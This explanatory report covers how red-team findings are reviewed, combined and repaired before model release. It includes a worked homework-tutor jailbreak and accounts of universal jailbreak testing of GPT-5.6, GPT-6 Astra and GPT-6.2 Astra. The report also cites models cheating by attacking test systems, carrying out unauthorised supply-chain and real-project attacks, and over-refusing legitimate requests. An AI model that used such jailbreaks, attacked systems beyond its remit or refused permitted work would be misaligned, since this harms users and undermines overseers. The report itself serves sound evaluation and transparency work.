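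Another group of clinicians agreed with each other much more. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations in which some of the users were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians read each conversation and filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear question about safety. Their answers determined one of four ratings on each of five dimensions. Alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians agreed on 75% of the ratings.

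The form probably helped, because it is easier to agree on whether a chatbot asked a question than on how empathetic it sounded. But the two studies used different conversations, scales and raters, so comparing them doesn't show how much the form helped. The six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the form, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. They may have agreed partly because they had learned the same approach.

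In 27.5% of disagreements between pairs of these clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". Disagreement was highest, at 34%, over how well the chatbot guided people to human help, and Bentley and colleagues suggest the definitions there need more work.

Writing clear criteria can take experts a lot of time. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed 11 rounds of review, discussion and trial scoring with clinicians to settle 22 criteria for chatbots' conversations with teenagers.

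Disagreement among experts also makes it harder to check an automated judge. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated exchanges between simulated users and chatbots. Two clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.41, while a clinician's ratings and an automated judge's correlated at 0.49. This doesn't mean the judge was more accurate, because a judge that makes few random errors can match a typical clinician better than another clinician does, even if it overlooks the same problems they do.

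All these experts judged conversations about mental health. Security testers might agree more often than biologists because they can run code to check it, while biologists often have no safe test and must rely on judgement, as the psychiatrists did.

### Turning three verdicts into one

If three reviewers read each flagged attempt, the team needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of real findings and wrongly accepts 10% of false ones, and their errors are independent. The chance that a majority accepts a real finding is the chance that all three accept it plus the chance that exactly two do:

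0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90%

The table shows how this rule and two others apply to the tutor's retest, in which the judge flagged 575 attempts and only 80 were real successes.

| Who must accept | Share of real findings accepted | Share of false ones accepted | Real findings on the tutor's list | False ones on the tutor's list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer, working alone | 80% | 10% | 64 | 50 | 56% |
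| Any one of three | 99% | 27% | 79 | 134 | 37% |
| At least two of three | 90% | 3% | 72 | 14 | 84% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% | 41 | 0 or 1 | 99% |

A majority of three reviewers misses fewer real findings and accepts fewer false ones than a single reviewer does. Accepting any finding that at least one reviewer accepts suits a first pass for severe harms, where missing a real finding is worse than checking a false one. Requiring all three to agree makes sense if acting on a false finding would be very expensive, but it discards nearly half of the real ones.

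The company can reach the same majority verdicts with less work. Three people reading all 575 attempts at ten minutes each would take about 288 hours. If two people read everything and a third reads only the 115 or so attempts on which they disagree, the total falls to about 211 hours.

The figures are calculated as if the third reader were as independent as the others. STAR's arbitrators were less independent because they saw the earlier ratings and reasons. This gave them more information, but a persuasive mistake could also have influenced them.

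### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Reviewers with similar training are likely to share some errors. Suppose one real finding in ten uses a trick that none of the three reviewers recognises, and all three wrongly accept one false flag in 20. Each reviewer still catches 80% of real findings and accepts 10% of false flags, and their other errors are independent. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of real findings accepted, then the share of false flags accepted.

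| Who must accept | Independent errors | Some shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99% and 27% | 90% and 19% | 80% and 10% |
| At least two of three | 90% and 3% | 87% and 6% | 80% and 10% |
| All three | 51% and 0.1% | 63% and 5% | 80% and 10% |

Shared errors reduce confidence in a unanimous verdict the most. If the three reviewers' errors are independent, 99% of the findings they all accept from the tutor's list are real. If they share some errors, they all accept about 51 real findings and 25 false ones, so only 67% are real. If their errors are identical, the second and third reviewers add no information.

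Kappa can't detect shared errors, because reviewers who make the same mistakes agree with each other. A team can look for these errors by planting attempts with known verdicts and counting how often all the reviewers get the same one wrong. It can also choose reviewers with different backgrounds, who will probably disagree more often but whose agreement is stronger evidence that a verdict is correct.

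### Adjudicate, escalate or report the split

A vote is a poor way to settle some disagreements. If two mathematics teachers outvote a chemist on a chemistry answer, the majority may well be wrong.

Adjudication works when more evidence could settle the question. The adjudicator might reread the conversation, rerun the attack or check the tool record, and then explain the decision. If the dispute is about an unclear rule, the adjudicator should rewrite the rule so that the same dispute doesn't recur in the next batch, and apply the new version to earlier cases too.

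A team should escalate a case when nobody on the panel knows enough to judge it, or when a reviewer who does thinks the harm could be severe. One credible warning justifies a closer look even if two other reviewers disagree, though the team doesn't have to count it as a confirmed finding yet.

Bentley and colleagues used the majority rating and let the psychologist on the panel decide when all three clinicians differed, which happened in only one of 450 cases. In the 113 cases where two clinicians outvoted a third, the psychologist was outvoted just seven times, compared with about 38 if each member had been equally likely to dissent. The psychologists may have been more reliable, or closer to the middle of the group's opinion. A tiebreaker of this kind would have changed little there, but it could matter a great deal on a panel like the one with Experts A and C.

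If the reviewers accept the same facts and the same rule but still disagree about the harm, the report to the release team should include the split. "Two reviewers rated this mild; one rated it serious because teachers would lose sight of struggling pupils" is more informative than "moderate", a rating that perhaps no reviewer gave. The release team still has to make a decision, but it will know what the reviewers disagreed about.

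### Noise or evidence

Averaging reviewers' ratings is the standard way to handle disagreement, and there is a reasonable case for it. If their errors are random, averaging partly cancels them out. In the psychiatrists' study, the pooled intraclass correlation rose from 0.27 for one rater to 0.53 for the average of three. Developers also can't leave every dispute open, because they have to decide whether to change the model. Weidinger and colleagues, who value disagreement, accept that red-teaming has to produce clear safety recommendations.

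Jafari and colleagues object that the psychiatrists' disagreements were not random. Expert A scored higher than Expert C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. More ratings from the same people would make the average more precise, but it would still be a midpoint between two standards. On the question of an AI system's limits, a 4 from one expert and a 2 from the other would average to a 3, a score neither thought was right. Averaging can also hide a harm that only a minority of reviewers can recognise, as with the indirect slurs in STAR.

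Both views can be right about different disagreements. To help tell which applies, the team can give each reviewer some of the same attempts again several weeks later, without the earlier verdicts. Reviewers who contradict themselves are adding noise, which averaging or training will help reduce. If reviewers repeat their own verdicts but still differ from each other, they are probably applying different rules, knowledge or values, and the team should ask for their reasons before combining the verdicts.

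Because reviewers differ consistently, a developer can also influence its results by choosing its reviewers. Expert A's ratings of 360 replies averaged 3.8 out of 5 on the question of an AI system's limits, while Expert C's ratings of the same replies averaged 2.1. A company that hired only people like Expert A would report higher scores without changing its chatbot. If developers published each reviewer's ratings separately, with names removed if necessary, outsiders could see how much the results depend on who the reviewers were.

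## How reviewed findings are used before release

Once reviewers have confirmed a finding and recorded any disagreement about it, engineers have until the release date to reproduce the attack, repair the system, retest it, add the attack to a regression set, and tell the people who decide on the release what risk remains. The regression set is a stored collection of attacks that once worked, which the team reruns on every new version to check that old weaknesses have not returned.

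### Repairing the homework tutor

The tutor's reviewer reported that pupils could get finished answers by deliberately submitting wrong ones. The engineers first repeat the attack themselves, since a mistake in the reviewer's setup could look like a weakness in the tutor. They then consider two repairs. They could add a filter rule that blocks conversations closely resembling the reported ones, or they could retrain the tutor to point out the mistaken step and leave the pupil to finish the exercise. Suppose they try each repair separately and run every test 100 times:

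| Test | Before repair | With the filter rule | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported conversations that get an answer | 30% | 0% | 1% |
| Reworded conversations that get an answer | 28% | 24% | 3% |
| Multiple-choice attacks that get an answer | 35% | 35% | 9% |
| Honest mistakes that get useful help | 96% | 95% | 88% |

The filter rule does slightly better than retraining on the reported conversations, so a team that replayed only those would choose it. But a pupil can get round the rule by changing a few words, because the tutor still behaves as before. Retraining changes what the reviewer identified as the cause, the tutor's habit of putting its permission to correct mistakes above its ban on giving answers. It also weakens the multiple-choice attack, in which a pupil asks about each option in turn. The engineers did not train against that attack, so this improvement is good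 evidence that the reviewer's explanation was right.

The retrained tutor gives useful help less often to pupils who make honest mistakes. Retraining may also take weeks, while the company can add a filter rule in an afternoon. A sensible team might use the rule until the retrained tutor is ready.

The engineers then add all three groups of attacks to the regression set. They also add the honest mistakes, so that the tests catch any later repair that stops attacks by making the tutor useless. They tell the release team that the deliberate mistake still works about 3% of the time and the multiple-choice attack about 9%, and that nobody has tried either attack in a language other than English.

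### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's automated search, four private organisations and AISI all looked for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its release in July 2026. OpenAI prioritised universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would soon find the attack impractical.

OpenAI tested whether a jailbreak would be useful in practice by trying it on CyberGym, a benchmark of cyber security tasks, and counting the tasks that an attacker could complete despite the safeguards. With the best jailbreak from the automated search, an attacker could complete 10.0% of the tasks at first and 0% after further repairs. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's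 capability.

The fall from 10.0% to 0% seems to reflect mostly better filters. Those last two figures show that when nothing blocked the model, it completed just as many tasks without a jailbreak as with one, so its own refusals can have played little part. OpenAI gives no result for reworded versions of the attack.

Other results fit this reading. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 had. In its September announcement about Astra, OpenAI said its GPT-5.6 work had improved the system around the model, including coverage of the jailbreaks that its search had found. It said it had since invested more in the model itself.

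A jailbreak counted as universal only if the private organisations used it to get forbidden output on several different examples. OpenAI then tried the promising jailbreaks on longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI says it mitigated every finding from these organisations before launch, but it does not say how many there were or how it retested each fix.

AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round up to the launch. Some let the model work through long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared not to reduce its performance on public benchmarks. OpenAI ranks jailbreaks of this kind as the most serious in its threat model. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI had reported,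 but AISI expected to find similar ones with further testing.

AISI found jailbreaks in every round despite OpenAI's repairs, which suggests that the repairs mostly blocked particular jailbreaks rather than removing the underlying weakness. The later rounds may still have been harder, but OpenAI doesn't report how many rounds there were or how long each one took. AISI also had inside access that real attackers lack.

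OpenAI released GPT-5.6 because it judged that other barriers made the remaining risk acceptable. It can restrict or ban suspicious accounts, and it reserves the most sensitive capabilities for vetted users. In OpenAI's tests, the model could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. OpenAI also published results for its monitoring system on a deliberately difficult set of cases, where it caught 94.8% of the risky biology cases but only 80.6% of the cyber ones. The new cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, but they sometimes interrupted legitimate users' harmless work.

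### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber risk. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. A jailbreak of Astra would therefore be more useful to an attacker than the same jailbreak of GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives separate results for old jailbreaks, variations on them and new searches. Regression tests showed no material decline in resistance to old jailbreaks. The cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model writes exploits for known vulnerabilities. Systematic variations on established attacks also failed there, which is better evidence of a real repair than the failure of the original jailbreaks.

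New automated searches nevertheless found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI made fixes and was still testing them against new and adapted attacks when it published the results. It estimates that one part of the search took 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, but this counts only the target model's computing, so it is not comparable with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6.

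Four private organisations also tested Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak counted only if it produced behaviour that the policies forbid and left the model capable enough to carry out the task. Astra's better defences probably explain much of the difference from GPT-5.6, but the testing conditions also changed. The private testers of GPT-5.6 could read the safety monitor's reasoning. For Astra, OpenAI mentions only feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack, and having less information would probably make jailbreaks harder to find.

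OpenAI's system card for Astra doesn't mention AISI in its account of jailbreak testing, although it has sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how easy its reasoning is to monitor. Readers therefore can't tell from the card whether AISI's testers, who jailbroke GPT-5.6 in every round, could still jailbreak its successor, Astra.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's biological safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. It still answered about one in six of the requests it should have refused, but those answers may not all be dangerous, since SecureBio noted when assessing GPT-5.6 Sol that the risk of such replies varied a good deal.

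### What the 91.5% refusal rate measures

OpenAI's most prominent figure for Astra is that it refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence intervals, 88.4% to 94.4% and 53.9% to 64.1%, are far apart, so chance does not explain the difference. OpenAI tested the models without their production safeguards, so the figures measure the models' own refusals.

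The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage over earlier GPT models. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote the jailbreaks with instructions to break those earlier models. Such attacks tend to lower the older models' scores, and OpenAI says the low scores are to be expected.

Astra also trained against some of the attackers whose work is in the set. To check whether its resistance extended further, OpenAI had a held-out attacker, one that had supplied no training data, write half of the jailbreaks. OpenAI reports only the combined rate, but that is enough to calculate a minimum for the held-out half. If Astra refused every jailbreak in the other half, its refusal rate on the held-out half was:

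2 × 91.5% − 100% = 83%

Any failure in the other half would raise the held-out rate. Astra therefore resisted most attacks from an attacker it had not trained against, which is a stronger result than the 91.5% alone supports.

However, a set of old findings contains only attacks that a person or program has already found, so it can't show how a model would resist an undiscovered strategy. The two reviewers in the earlier example found 42 of an estimated 60 weaknesses. If the company repaired all 42, the system would score 100% on its regression set and still have an estimated 18 weaknesses. Holding out an attacker helps, but it tests only the strategies that attacker tends to produce. In Astra's own results, the old cyber jailbreaks failed on ExploitBench, but new searches still found others.

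OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers comes closer to measuring how well a model resists unknown strategies. These attackers talk to the model and change their approach based on its replies. Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget. Astra did better than earlier models, and OpenAI says the attackers were quite different from those it had used in training.

A high refusal rate may also mean that a model refuses too much. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks. But OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

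### Weaknesses that return

Regression tests are most useful when a new model loses a protection that its predecessor had. This seems to have happened with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted how readily both models refuse high-risk requests after they became less resistant to jailbreaks. In the same commentary, thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly fixed.

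SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how a similar finding was discovered and retested. SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings on October 30. With the system's biological classifiers turned off, an early variant rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening, although the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the benchmark. SecureBio received new launch candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release.

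Every version with full production safeguards refused the task throughout, so testers who had only the finished product would have missed the problem. The weakness would have mattered if an attacker had later got past the classifiers. SecureBio says the retest succeeded on the same task that exposed the fault. Like the replayed conversations in the tutor example, the retest is weaker evidence about other requests the early variant might have answered.

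OpenAI used a harder retest for another problem in GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers can try to extract the model's hidden reasoning and use it to train a rival model without the same safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers able to adapt to the defences succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Such attackers will often find a way round a repair if one exists, so this result is stronger evidence than the 0% for GPT-5.6, which covered a single jailbreak. However, the test was internal and used automated attackers, and people might succeed where those attackers failed.

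### The release decision

If engineers can't fix a weakness in time, the developer may delay the release, restrict who can use the model, or record the weakness as an accepted risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside users. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI says it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

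When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it let only a small group of testers use the model's advanced cyber capabilities. This restriction limits how many people can try a jailbreak on the most dangerous version, though it does not fix the jailbreak.

The people who decide on a release also need to reconsider old risks for each new model, because a jailbreak can do more harm when the model is more capable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a test in which AISI asked three models to take over a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the safeguards, so the test measured what a fully jailbroken model could do and not how hard it would be to jailbreak. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting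 position than AISI had intended. Even so, a universal jailbreak like those AISI found in GPT-5.6 would be riskier in either newer model.

### What outsiders can learn

The table compares what OpenAI disclosed about jailbreak testing for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra with what SecureBio disclosed about its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra, from SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
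| Reviewers' expertise | AISI and four unnamed private organisations with red-teaming experience | SecureBio and four unnamed private organisations with red-teaming experience | SecureBio's own team |
| Hours | Length of private testing and GPU hours, but no expert hours | GPU hours for part of the search, but no expert hours | Dates of access, first findings and final report |
| Access | The monitor's reasoning and classifier verdicts, plus exact policy wording for AISI | Feedback on blocking decisions at each stage | The same model with different safeguards on or off |
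| Scoring rule | Forbidden output on several examples, then agentic benchmarks | Gain in forbidden behaviour, then loss of capability | Refusals on a benchmark, with methods in a separate technical report |
| Agreement between reviewers | Not given | Not given | Methods in a separate technical report |
| Findings left unrepaired | None from private testers; AISI expected to find more | Repairs to new jailbreaks still under test | No refusal failures on the reported task after the update |

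OpenAI's accounts include most of the details needed to understand how the tests were designed, but little about the people who judged the results or how often they agreed on severity.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier in its repair to Claude Fable 5 has a block rate of more than 99%, but this figure, like the 0% for GPT-5.6, applies to a single technique.

Tests by outsiders can considerably change the assessment of a model. In one of OpenAI's tests, models faced extremely difficult hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did. But in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may be right, because the tests used different scenarios, although neither let Astra's cyber safeguards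 intervene. OpenAI's test alone would have given too favourable an impression of Astra compared with the older model.

Outside investigators can also look for causes. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on a real software project during one of AISI's evaluations. AISI (2026) published an incident report, then strengthened its isolation and monitoring while it investigated why the model did this. Anthropic carried out a separate analysis. Better isolation would prevent a repeat in AISI's tests, but anyone who uses the model elsewhere needs to know the cause.

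### The case for withholding details

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A working jailbreak can help attackers until the developer fixes the weakness, and may work on other companies' models for longer. Details of the monitoring system could help attackers avoid it. For Astra, OpenAI published a summary of an internal report on its safeguards and left out information that it thought attackers could use. Keeping the regression set private also keeps the test useful, because a developer that trains on published attacks will score well on them without necessarily making its model safer.

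But withholding the evidence means outsiders have to trust the developer's claims about its own product. When OpenAI says it mitigated every private finding on GPT-5.6, a reader can't tell whether it retrained the model, added a filter for each reported message, or did something in between. The tutor example shows how different those repairs can be even when they score almost the same on a replay.

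Much of the missing information would be of little use to an attacker. A developer could publish the number of findings at each level of severity, the number still open, the reviewers' fields and hours, how often the reviewers agreed, and the success rate of each attack before and after repair, on both the original wording and new variations. A count of open findings would not alert attackers that there is something to look for, because OpenAI already states that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. OpenAI has also published the share of difficult cyber cases that its monitor misses, which is arguably more useful to an attacker than a count.

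A trusted outside body could rerun the attacks privately and publish only the results. OpenAI already shares with selected outsiders some biological threat scenarios that it considers too dangerous to publish. AISI's testing rounds on GPT-5.6 came close to this arrangement for jailbreaks, and they produced the least favourable result in OpenAI's account. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks. If several developers adopt it, outsiders could compare the severity of open findings across companies without seeing the attacks.
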